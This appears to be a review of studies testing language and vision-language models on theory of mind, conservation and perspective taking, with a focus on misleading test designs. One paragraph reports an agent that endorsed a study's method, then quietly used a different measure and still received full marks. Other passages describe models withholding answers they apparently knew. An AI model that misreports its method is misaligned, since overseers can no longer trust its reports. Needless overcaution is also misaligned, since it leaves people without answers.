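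These results weaken the broader conclusion of Patel and colleagues, who attribute the collapse to the transformer, the design nearly all current language models share. They argue that it has no separate mechanism for holding on to a goal and suppressing other responses. If the design alone caused the problem, larger models of the same design should not do so much better. Patel said that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, although he expected this to teach them the particular task and not a general form of control.

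Still, both of the later studies tested single words, and GPT-4o also did well on short lists, so their results do not show whether large models of 2026 can name forty mismatched colours without running code. The collapse on long lists remains a well-controlled result about the models that Patel and colleagues tested.

### What a re-test can settle

If a model fails a test but passes a changed version, the original failure may have been a false negative, as with the river-crossing puzzles. Alternatively, the change may have let the model pass by using a shortcut, as may have happened when models were asked to write a Tower of Hanoi program.

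When a retest reduces a failure but doesn't eliminate it, the remaining errors still need an explanation. With code, GPT-4 matched people overall on the letter-string problems but repaired none of the 20 faulty sequences. The remaining errors could come from a missing ability or another flaw in the test, and many of them came from problems with more than one reasonable answer.

If a model still fails after researchers remove a task demand, that demand was not the whole cause of the failure. Each plausible demand they rule out strengthens the case that the model lacks the ability. The Stroop study ruled out several at once by including strings of Xs, while letting models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages ruled out little more than the length of the answer.

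All of this reasoning requires researchers to test the same model both times, as Webb and colleagues did when they gave GPT-4 access to code and Long and colleagues did when they raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 may have scored 99% on the shuffled alphabet because it learned something that GPT-4 never did, so its score doesn't show that GPT-4 had the same ability and a bad test hid it. Similarly, we can't tell what a child understood at five from her passing a conservation test at eight.

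Researchers can't always go back to the older model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-3 while Lewis and Mitchell were still running their experiments, so they could not test it on the digit grids or on the harder problems with symbols.

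## How can a model pass a test without the ability?

A model can pass a test without the ability if the answers were in its training data, if some detail of the questions gives the answers away, or if one of its habits happens to produce the answers marked correct. All of these problems have come up in the dispute over whether language models have theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and know. To expose shortcuts, researchers altered the stories in existing tests, and many models that had passed the originals then failed. But the altered stories also made new demands, so it was open to dispute whether the failures showed that the models lacked the ability.

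### Leaked answers, surface cues and lucky habits

A test is contaminated when its items, or close variants of them, are in a model's training data. This happens easily because published tests often appear online with their answers. Suppose a model can solve 40 of 100 items and has memorised the answers to half of the other 60. It scores 70%, but would score only 40% on new items of the same kind. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, point out that OpenAI acknowledged training GPT-4 on test data from BIG-bench, a public collection of tests.

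Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a kind of contamination they call "training away". Researchers publish an item that a model fails, the company updates the model with that item, and the model then passes. They compare this to a multiplication program that looks up every answer in a table. Whenever it gets a problem wrong, the right answer goes into the table, so its score rises even though it never learns to multiply. They recommend testing openly available models, because a downloaded copy doesn't change.

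A surface cue is a detail that lets a model answer correctly without the ability being tested. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model may correctly answer that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. A good control item would have Anne leave the fork in the bedroom and Sally move it to the kitchen.

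A model can pass a test through a response habit, as a child can pass a conservation test by always saying "same". If the right answer to every question is that a character did not know something, a model that always says so gets full marks. Shapira and colleagues checked for this by comparing models with a baseline that always gives a test's most common answer. On one of their six tests, even the best of 15 models did worse than the baseline.

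### The popcorn and the cat

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several models 40 false-belief stories of two kinds. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and then Mark moves the cat to a box. John should still think the cat is in the basket. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks, and Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

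In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed these two stories so that the character no longer had a reason to hold the false belief. The model still usually answered as if the character held it.

| Change to the story | Old answer, now wrong | Probability the model gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% |
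| A friend has told Sam that the bag contains popcorn, and Sam believes her | Chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | First container | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | Basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to tell him about the move | Basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Basket | 99% |

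The answers also depended on trivial details of the prompt. When Ullman asked what Sam loved eating instead of what she believed, the model favoured popcorn for the transparent bag, by 58% to 36%. In an earlier version of the story, an accidental extra space made it favour chocolate.

Ullman argued that a few such failures should count for more than many successes. If a machine answers 100 easy multiplication questions but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should conclude that it has learned more than 99% of multiplication.

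### Kosinski's reply

Kosinski objected that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 stories, and that a few failures don't show how often a model fails. But he made his own test much stricter in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), which the journal *PNAS* published in 2024. Each of the 40 tasks now had a false-belief story and three controls in which the character's belief was true. For example, Sam might look inside the bag before reading the label. Kosinski also reversed all four stories, so that popcorn and chocolate changed places. To solve a task, a model had to answer all 16 questions about these eight stories correctly, so it could not succeed by assuming that the character is always wrong.

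| Version of the test | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original stories | 90% | 95% |
| Improved stories | 60% | Not given |
| Improved stories with true-belief controls | 20% | 75% |

The fall from 90% to 20% suggests that many of the older model's successes were false positives, although part of the fall may come from the scoring. A model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get all 16 right only 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19). By the same arithmetic, GPT-4's 75% corresponds to about 98% accuracy on each question. Kosinski compared GPT-4's score to that of six-year-old children.

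Shapira and colleagues altered more of the original stories. GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original stories about moved objects. It scored 83.3% when someone told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent, and 0% when the object sat on top of them.

These results fit with GPT-4's success on Kosinski's controls, which stated that the character had looked inside, watched the move or heard about it. In the stories on which GPT-4 scored zero, it had to infer what the character would see on coming back into the room. So GPT-4 could often adjust its answer about a character's belief when the story supplied the reason, but not when it had to infer that reason.

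The older text-davinci-002 scored 66.7% with transparent containers and 71.4% with objects on top, but it did not necessarily understand the stories better. The character's belief is true in both kinds of story, so a model can pass by naming the object's current location and ignoring the character.

### A test that misjudged two models

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with 1,907 people. In the main part of the study, each model took each of five tests in 15 separate sessions. The researchers wrote new items for the four tests that were already public. GPT-4 did about as well on the new items as on the old ones, so it had not simply memorised the wording. It could still have learned the typical plots, because the new stories followed the same logic as the originals.

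One test used stories about faux pas, remarks that cause offence because the speaker doesn't know or realise something. In one story, Jill has just bought curtains and put them up in her new house. Her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will get new ones. The model has to say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer is no, as it is for every story in the test.

LLaMA2-70B was the weakest model overall, but it beat people on this test, with a perfect score in all but one session. GPT-4 did worse than people, and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong. But only 2 of 349 responses from the GPT models said that the speaker had known. Their usual mistake was to reply that the story did not give enough information.

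Strachan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had identified the most likely explanation but was too cautious to commit to it. So they asked it whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly, which suggests its earlier failures were false negatives.

The right answer was still always "didn't know", so a model could also have earned the perfect score by attributing ignorance out of habit. To rule this out, the researchers wrote six new stories in three versions each. One version implied that the speaker didn't know, one implied that the speaker did, and one gave no clue. They gave the stories to the models and to 900 people.

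GPT-4's answers changed with the story, as people's did, and it said it was unsure in 42 of 90 responses when there was no clue. LLaMA2-70B chose "didn't know" more often for a real faux pas than for the version without a clue, but it did not clearly distinguish that version from the one in which the speaker evidently knew. It also said that somebody had made an inappropriate remark in every version of every story. Its perfect score on the original test was therefore at least partly a false positive, because the answers it tended to give were the ones marked correct, and the test had wrongly ranked it above GPT-4.

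### Do altered stories test beliefs?

The altered false-belief stories can also give misleading results. Kosinski pointed out that a model may fail the transparent-bag story because it does not understand transparency, not because it can't reason about beliefs. He compared this to a notorious intelligence test item that underprivileged children failed because they did not know what a regatta was.

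People find the altered stories hard too. Strachan and colleagues gave them to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. The GPT models also did badly, and Hu and colleagues note that the models did significantly worse than people. Researchers had assumed that the changes were trivial for anyone with theory of mind. The human results show why researchers need to test people before they treat a model's failure as evidence that it lacks theory of mind.

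Putting a scene into words can also give readers hints that they wouldn't get from watching it. Someone who watches Sam pick up a plastic bag already knows that she can't taste what is inside. A reader who is told this may wonder why the writer mentioned it, and conclude that Sam has to rely on the label. Hu and colleagues also criticise a story by Shapira and colleagues in which a hard drive of audio files is "confusingly" labelled "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, so she should believe that the drive contains audio. But the word "confusingly" suggests that somebody will be confused.

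Children in Piaget's experiments may have gone wrong for a similar reason, by looking for a purpose behind the experimenter's pointless second question. Language models may be especially prone to this kind of error. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful leads them to treat every detail in a prompt as important. Writers also rarely mention that a character correctly believes something obvious, so models have seen few such stories.

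These objections do not explain all of the failures. Ullman's question about Mark adds no transparent objects and requires no physical reasoning, because Mark moved the cat himself. However, the story ends with the statement that neither man knows what happened while they were away, which could mislead a careless reader. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list the extra demands of each item and write controls for them. For example, in the transparent-bag story, a tester could first ask whether Sam can see the popcorn. If the model answers yes but still says that Sam believes the bag contains chocolate, the word "transparent" did not cause the failure.

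### What newer models do

Most of these results come from 2022 and 2023 models. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested several reasoning models on 14 new stories they wrote using seven of Ullman's alterations. A model got full marks for a right answer with correct reasoning, and half marks if it came close or corrected itself when asked to explain.

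| Model | Transparent containers, moved object (2 stories) | Object on top of containers (2 stories) | Other alterations (10 stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Grok-3-mini | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0% | 85% |
| Claude, without reasoning | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The models solved most of the stories that their predecessors had failed, and reasoning helped Claude. But they still struggled with the two alterations on which GPT-4 had scored zero. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest, although he could see the flower as soon as he walked in.

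De Haan and colleagues argue that these stories are hard because a reader has to picture the scene. Claude's summary looks like evidence of a shortcut, in which the model recognises a famous plot and supplies the usual ending, but they point out that a model relying only on the famous plot should also have failed the other alterations.

A poor grasp of transparency probably doesn't explain the failures, since the same models solved nearly all the stories based on the transparent bag. Ullman's bag story mentions that the contents are visible, whereas his story about the cat leaves the reader to work this out. Both explanations could therefore be partly right if models fall back on the familiar plot when nothing in the text rules it out. A simple control would add a sentence saying that Adu sees the flower when he comes in. There were only four such stories, and the models' answer is defensible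 if Adu decides where to look before he enters the room.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested many more models, though smaller ones. They gave 41 openly available models 192 passages, half with true beliefs and half with false ones, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two locations. Only 14 of the models were reliably sensitive to whether the character had seen the move. The best model was right 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters.

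The study also found that both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the last sentence began "John thinks the book is in the" than when it began "John looks for the book in the". We often say "thinks" when we suspect that someone is wrong. A test made up entirely of false beliefs would reward anyone who relied on this surface cue.

Even a model that passes both true- and false-belief stories may not be using an ability specific to reasoning about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) looked inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while it solved such stories. They found a group of attention heads (components that carry information between words) that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same pattern appeared with stories about outdated photographs,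 which involve nobody's beliefs. The model still has to track what changed and what the character believes or the photograph shows, so this is not a shortcut like choosing the kitchen because forks belong there. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has machinery specific to beliefs.

### Potemkin understanding

A model may also give a correct definition of a concept and then misapply it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this after Potemkin villages, façades meant to look like real settlements. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and acknowledged this when asked.

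Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to reveal the mistake. The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone.

To state this formally, let an interpretation f sort every possible example or definition of a concept into valid (1) and invalid (0), and let f* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if no smaller set would do and every human interpretation f meets this condition:

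if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

Some sets of questions are enough to test whether a person understands a concept, because anyone who misunderstands it would get at least one wrong. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in such a set correctly but gets other questions about the concept wrong. This can happen only if models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't. A model may then pass an exam that works for people without understanding the concept, even if none of the questions leaked into its training data.

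The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using definitions as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they misapplied a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | About 28% |
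| Write an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ in the first row because blind guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that a score of 1 means the models did no better than guessing. A score of 0.55 therefore means that the models got just over a quarter of these questions wrong.

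One objection is that a definition is too weak a keystone. A student can recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it, and models have seen many definitions in their training text. In response, the researchers also required correct answers to several classification questions. With this stricter requirement, the models' performance on further questions improved only modestly, so relying on a single definition doesn't fully explain the problem.

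Another objection is that people might also fail the harder tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues replied with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but such examples don't show how often people would fail the tasks. The tasks also require more than understanding the concept. To write a rhyming poem on a set subject, a model has to meet several conditions at once and know how words sound, though it learned from written text. A model that fails may still understand rhyme, in which case the result is a false negative.

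### Is the understanding missing or hard to reach?

When GPT-4o recognises that its own line does not rhyme, it evidently has some of the relevant knowledge but failed to use it while writing. If it could not recognise the bad rhyme, its definition would more likely have been just a memorised sentence. Mancoridis and colleagues tested for this difference by asking models to produce examples and non-examples of a concept, then asking them in a separate conversation which was which.

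The score is again twice the rate of disagreement, so 1 means no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.64, which means it contradicted itself about 32% of the time. This suggests uneven access, because the model could not have been right both times. DeepSeek R1 scored only 0.04, yet it failed 52% of the editing tasks. Its errors look more like a stable misunderstanding, a difficulty with editing or a disagreement with the graders. The label "potemkin understanding" therefore seems to cover different problems in different models.

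More recent studies have found similar, though often smaller, gaps between what models know and what they do. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) examined cancer treatment decisions and found that models had the relevant clinical knowledge but did not commit to a decision in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. This resembles GPT-4's caution about faux pas. The gap was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but only because it committed more readily, often to the wrong decision.

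*DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in a crisis, notes that a reply that leaves out something important looks the same whether the model could not provide it or merely didn't. When the researchers gave models back their own accounts of what was missing, the models met the criterion 53.2% of the time. So at least some of the omissions were not due to inability, but the remaining failures could have either cause.

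A model's statements can also be a poor guide to its actions in a longer task. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) had models write a plan before carrying out simulated laboratory experiments. Decisions stated in full in a model's plan earned 87% of the available marks, while decisions the plan did not mention still earned 62%. Grading only the plans would have given models too much credit for some decisions and too little for others.

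Grading only the final answer can let a model pass without the ability being tested. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes how Claude Sonnet 5 answered a research question about trade. It found the original study and described its method as well defined and replicable, but then used a different measure and a different statistical test. Its conclusion happened to point in the right direction, so it received full marks.

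## What do conservation and perspective-taking tests show about vision-language models?

Researchers have adapted Piaget's tasks for vision-language models by replacing the live demonstration with photographs or video frames. In the largest conservation test, most models up to 2025 tended to answer "same" whether or not the quantity had changed, though a few of the best could often tell whether it had. On perspective-taking tests, even models from 2026 do much better from the camera's position than from someone else's. The reasons for these failures are less clear, partly because several of the tests have flaws.

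### High scores without controls

*Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation Without Understanding More-or-Less* (Luo, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4o. In one kind of task, the models saw three photographs of a change, such as coloured water in a tall glass, a hand pouring it, and the water in a short glass. GPT-4o was right 97% of the time. In the other kind, the models saw a single picture like the last one in a series and had to compare two rows or two lengths. GPT-4o was right 31% of the time overall and 22% of the time on number. When it was wrong on number, it chose the denser row as having more, whereas young children make the opposite error and choose the longer row.

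The researchers concluded that models understand conservation without understanding "more" and "less". This is possible, because you can know that spreading out one of two equal rows leaves them equal without counting either. But in the tasks that showed a transformation, the quantity always stayed the same, so a model that always answered "same" would have scored 100%. The study, like the naughty teddy experiment, needed cases in which the quantity changed.

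### Adding real changes

*Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) added such cases in a larger test, ConservationBench. Each of its 192 conservation videos has a matched control in which the quantity changes.

| Quantity | Conservation video | Control video |
|---|---|---|
| Number | A hand spreads out one of two equal rows of coins | The hand also adds a coin to that row |
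| Length | A hand moves one of two equal straws | The hand also changes the straw's length |
| Volume | A hand pours all the liquid into a glass of another shape | Much of the liquid stays in the first glass |
| Size | A hand reshapes a lump of playdough | Part of the playdough stays in the hand |

Models saw 3 to 16 frames from each video and chose one of three answers: the quantities were the same, or one or the other was larger. The researchers varied the number of frames, how they selected them and the wording of the question, so each of 112 models got 23,040 questions. They also gave 864 of the questions to six people.

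The models' average accuracy ranged from 20% to 69%. The last column of the table shows how often a model answered both the conservation question and its matched control correctly.

| | Conservation | Control | Average | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 44% | 69% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 36% | 64% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 45% | 60% | 37% |
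| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 65% | 52% | 58% | 31% |
| InternVL3.5-1B-MPO | 96% | 2% | 49% | 2% |
| Always answering "same" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

InternVL3.5-1B-MPO, a very small model, almost always answered "same", yet its average score ranked 20th out of 112, ahead of models many times its size. Scoring by matched pairs removes this advantage because no single answer is right for both videos in a pair.

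Models that did better on the conservation videos tended to do worse on the controls (r = −0.51). We would expect this if models differed mainly in their tendency to answer "same", since that answer raises scores on the conservation videos and lowers them on the controls.

But the best models did more than say "same" out of habit. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "same" to 94% of the conservation videos and to at most 56% of the controls, whereas a model with only that habit would say it equally often to both. Larger models also did somewhat better than smaller ones on the controls and about as well on the conservation videos. If they had merely been less inclined to say "same", they should have done worse on the conservation videos.

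All of these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since.

### What would a guesser score on pairs?

Luo and colleagues compare the pair scores with 33.3% and report that only three models beat chance. But 33.3% is the chance of guessing one question correctly. The chance of guessing both questions in a pair is 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%, and 27 of the 112 models scored higher than that.

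A model that ignores whether the quantity changed can do better than 11%, however. Suppose it answers "same" with probability p and gives the answer that is right for the control with probability q, whichever of the two videos it sees. Then:

chance of getting both right = p · q

Since p and q can't add up to more than 1, their product is at most 25%, when both are one half. A model could come close to 25% because the direction of many changes is predictable. The extra coin always goes into the row that the hand spreads out, and some of the liquid or playdough is always removed. Eight models scored above 25%, so their answers must have depended on some difference between the videos.

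A model can sometimes get a pair right without using conservation. The coin question asks whether the two rows in the final image have the same number of coins, so a model can count them and ignore what happened before. The researchers acknowledge that watching the change is helpful but unnecessary for number and length. The liquid and playdough pairs are a stricter test, because the final shape alone does not show whether any material is missing.

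### Answers to blank images

To measure how much the wording alone influenced the answers, the researchers gave 62 models the same questions with plain white images. The models mostly answered "same", for which the paper reports a figure of 85.7%. It compares this with an accuracy of about 60% on the real conservation videos and concludes that seeing the videos made the models worse.

The comparison depends on what the 85.7% measures. In the main text, it is the share of conservation questions that models answered "same" when the images were blank. According to the figure's caption, it is the share of "same" answers to the real videos that stayed "same" when the images were blank. The caption fits the numbers better. Once the images are blank, a conservation question and its control are identical, so models should answer "same" about equally often to both. Yet the corresponding figures for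 the other two answers are only 71.5% and 75.4%.

If the caption is right, 85.7% is not an accuracy and can't be compared directly with 60%. The conclusion still holds in a weaker form, because the overall share of "same" answers to blank images should lie between 71.5% and 85.7%, which is above 60%. The wording apparently inclined models to answer "same", and images of a longer row or a taller column of liquid led some of them to answer differently, as they do a child who judges by appearance.

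The researchers also repeated the experiment on ten models with "I don't know" added as an option. The models that did best on the conservation videos were still the most likely to answer "same" without seeing anything. So forcing the models to choose did not create this link, although the correlation does not show how often they answered "I don't know".

### Attempts to make the test easier

Luo and colleagues tried several ways of lowering the test's demands.

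| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Define conservation before the question (12 models) | 68–86% right on conservation videos, 1–13% on controls |
| Replace the video with a written description, or add one (12 models) | Coins and straws: still biased towards "same". Liquid and playdough: 1–4% right on conservation videos, 68–80% on controls |
| Show more frames | No reliable improvement |
| Ask the model to describe what happens before answering | Worse for coins and straws, no clear effect for liquid and playdough |
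| Say that the images show a continuous process | Slightly better for coins and straws, no clear effect for liquid and playdough |

More frames and different wording did not help the 15 best models either. This is fairly good evidence that the number of frames was not the main obstacle.

The definition is a poor test of whether the models had misunderstood the task. Its wording, that physical quantities "remain invariant under transformation", is close to an instruction to answer "same". A fairer instruction would have been that the quantity might or might not change.

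The written descriptions may also have left out details the models needed. They came from another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which was right on only 22% of the controls. People checked the descriptions, but an accurate description can still leave out the liquid at the bottom of the first glass. Such omissions could explain some of the failures with descriptions, which the researchers took as evidence that the models' reasoning was at fault as well as their vision.

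### Is the concept missing, or do models lose track?

A model might know that pouring leaves the amount unchanged and still fail because it can't follow what happens from one frame to the next. The researchers suspect a problem of this kind, noting that most vision-language models process images with components designed for still pictures and are weak at combining information over time. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the only model they examined internally, wrong "same" answers to controls were associated with more attention to the first frame and less to later ones. This is consistent with the model failing to update its initial interpretation.

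Models can fail to track objects even when a task doesn't require understanding quantity, as tests based on the shell game show. In this game, someone hides a ball under one of several cups and moves the cups around. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) reports that many clips in an existing test had transparent or distinctive cups, so a model could find the right one from a single frame. Its own test uses identical objects, so a model has to follow the movement. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) reports that models perform near chance on tests of this kind, and presents a model that carries information about hidden objects from frame to frame. Testing that model on ConservationBench would be a good way to check whether better tracking is enough to do well on it.

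Poor tracking does not easily explain the failures with coins, because the final image contains everything a model needs. It also does not fully explain an answer the researchers quote from Claude Sonnet 4.5, given in a control where some of the liquid stayed in the first glass. The model noticed that both glasses held liquid at the end and wrote that the original liquid seemed to have been divided between them. It still concluded that the second glass held as much as the first had at the start. The model also misjudged the levels, but it failed to use its own observation that the liquid seemed to have been divided.

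Researchers could separate the explanations by stating the crucial fact in the question, for example that a third of the liquid stayed behind. If a model then answered correctly, it probably failed the original test because it did not detect or retain that fact. If it still answered "same", a failure to track the liquid could not fully explain the error.

### A broader test of early abilities

*Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 230 models on CoreCognition, a set of 1,503 questions covering 12 abilities, including conservation and perspective taking. People scored 89% on conservation and 92% on perspective taking. GPT-4o scored 70% and 43%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 78% and 55%. Explaining the relevant concept in the prompt raised average accuracy across all 12 abilities by more than six percentage points,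 the largest gain from any change of wording tested.

Larger models tended to do worse on perspective taking. Li and colleagues suggest that these models have a stronger egocentric bias, a tendency to answer from the camera's position. But a lower score need not mean less ability. A larger model that reliably describes the camera's view will be wrong whenever the other person's view differs, so it can score lower than a small model that guesses and is sometimes right. As with children, consistent egocentric errors may be a step beyond guessing.

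QVQ-72B-Preview was an exception, scoring 83% on perspective taking but only 31% on understanding intentions, where GPT-4o scored 85%. Several other models had the same profile, so it would be worth checking how the researchers tested these models before concluding that they have near-human perspective taking.

To look for shortcuts, the researchers altered the pictures for 45 of the questions so that the opposite answer became correct. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions. Others did the reverse. People did equally well on both versions, but few models did. This is good evidence that models relied on familiar patterns, but 45 pairs are too few to show much about any one of the 12 abilities.

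### Can models tell what someone sees?

Tests of visual perspective taking in models use the same two levels as tests for children. Level 1 is judging whether someone sees a thing, and Level 2 is judging how it looks to them. *Beyond Recognition* (Góral, Ziarko and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 144 photographs of a toy figure with one object, such as a dog or a chair. Each photograph came with the same seven questions, some of which required no perspective taking. The table gives results for three of the models on five of the questions.

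| Question | GPT-4o | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What objects are there, apart from the figure? | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| In which compass direction is the object from the figure? | 99% | 96% | 90% |
| Which way is the figure facing? | 73% | 65% | 56% |
| Does the figure see the object? | 88% | 59% | 56% |
| Where is the object from the figure's perspective? | 59% | 40% | 35% |

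The models could nearly always recognise the object and say where it was, so poor recognition does not explain their later errors. On the yes-or-no question of whether the figure saw the object, only GPT-4o did much better than 50%, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer. Telling the models which way the figure was facing barely helped.

Claude 3 Sonnet failed 39 of the 144 Level 1 questions in an unusual way, often by answering that a toy can't see, although the question included an instruction to assume that this one could. These answers lowered its score but didn't hide much ability, since it got only 56 of the other 105 questions right (53%).

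Góral and colleagues treat the last question in the table as a test of Level 2, but a model could answer it with much less than Level 2 perspective-taking. The figure always faced towards or away from the object, so "front" or "back" was always at least part of the right answer, and the scoring gave full marks for one correct part. A model that always answered "front" would have scored 50%, which is higher than the scores of eight of the nine models. Deciding between front and back also requires little more than following the figure's line of sight.

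### Looking from another angle

In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested both levels more strictly with four OpenAI models. They showed the models a room from above, with a person in it and a symbol on the floor, such as a 6 or a 9. The models had trouble identifying which way the person faced, so the researchers added an arrow. They also checked that the models could read the symbols.

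Level 1 was easier than Level 2. On Level 1, o4-mini correctly said whether the person could see the symbol in 97–99% of cases when the person's view was close to the camera's or nearly opposite, and in 81–84% of cases at angles in between.

| Angle between the person's view and the camera's | GPT-4o-mini: which symbol does the person see? | o3: is it on the person's left or right? | o3: which symbol is on the person's left, or right? |
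|---|---|---|---|
| 0–45° | 82% | 61% | 77% |
| 45–90° | 51% | 56% | 52% |
| 90–135° | 21% | 50% | 27% |
| 135–180° | 7% | 66% | 31% |

GPT-4o-mini did worse as the angle between the person's view and the camera's grew. On left-right questions, the reasoning model o3 did best when the person faced the camera and no better than chance at some angles in between. Prunty and colleagues think that the reasoning models relied on a rule such as "swap left and right if the person faces me". The angles in between act as control items for this shortcut. People need more time as the angle grows, as if they were turning the scene in their minds. But o3 scored only 61% even when the two views nearly coincided, so something besides perspective taking must have caused some of its errors. It also gave many invalid answers.

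The same researchers tested whether models could use another person's perspective to follow a request. In the Director Task, a model sees a set of shelves, and a person on the other side asks for an object, such as the smallest star. Some compartments are closed at the back, so the model has to ignore any smaller star that only it can see. Other requests depend on left and right, and the person may say "from my point of view" or "from your point of view", so a model that always swaps the two sides will get some requests wrong.

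o3 was right 97% of the time when there was no hidden object to ignore, but only 37% when there was one. Having to reverse left and right lowered its accuracy only from 85% to 77%. Results were similar when the researchers drew the shelves with text characters, so difficulty reading the images was not the main problem. Oddly, o3 found it harder to use what the other person could see, which is Level 1 perspective-taking, than to reverse left and right. But the model also had to keep track of which objects were hidden while comparing sizes or positions, which adds a demand to Level 1. Adults also make mistakes on the Director Task, so comparing the models with people would help show how serious the models' errors are.

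### A monkey behind a card

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to isolate Level 2 perspective-taking with a simpler picture. A toy monkey sits behind an upright card with a short text on it, such as "81". The model has to choose what the monkey sees, and the correct answer is the text turned upside down, "18". The 103 models chose correctly 9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and chose the camera's view 76% of the time.

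However, the answer key is doubtful. It turns the text upside down, which would be right if the card lay flat on a table between the camera and the monkey. A monkey behind an upright card sees its back, which may be blank. If the card were transparent, the monkey would see a mirror image. One model reasoned that a "q" would look like a "p" from the other side, which is correct for a mirror image, but the key required "b". Few of the models' errors were of this kind, but a model might also assume that the card has the same text on both sides. Testing people would show whether they agree with the key.

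Wang and colleagues also tested 24 of the models separately on the two abilities they think the task requires. The models recognized that the monkey had a different view in 90% of cases, but worked out how rotated text would look in only 26%, barely better than guessing. The researchers argue that combining the two abilities is even harder for models than these scores suggest. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 100% on the first test and 50.5% on the second. Multiplying these scores predicts 50.5% on the monkey task, but the model scored only 33.9%.

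This calculation ignores lucky guesses. With four options, the share of rotation problems that the model could really solve is roughly:

(0.505 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.34

If the model gave the camera's view whenever it could not rotate the text, it would score 34% on the monkey task, almost exactly its actual score. The same calculation for InternVL2.5-38B gives 35%, and it scored 31%. Difficulty with rotation may explain most of these two models' failure, without assuming that they also have a special difficulty in combining abilities.

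### Newer models and drawn arrows

More recent models still do much better on questions from the camera's viewpoint than on those from other viewpoints. Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LeRF*, tested several models on questions from the viewpoints of the camera, someone or something in the picture, and an imagined observer.

| Model | Camera | Someone or something in the picture | Imagined observer |
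|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 81% | 56% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 83% | 50% | 46% |
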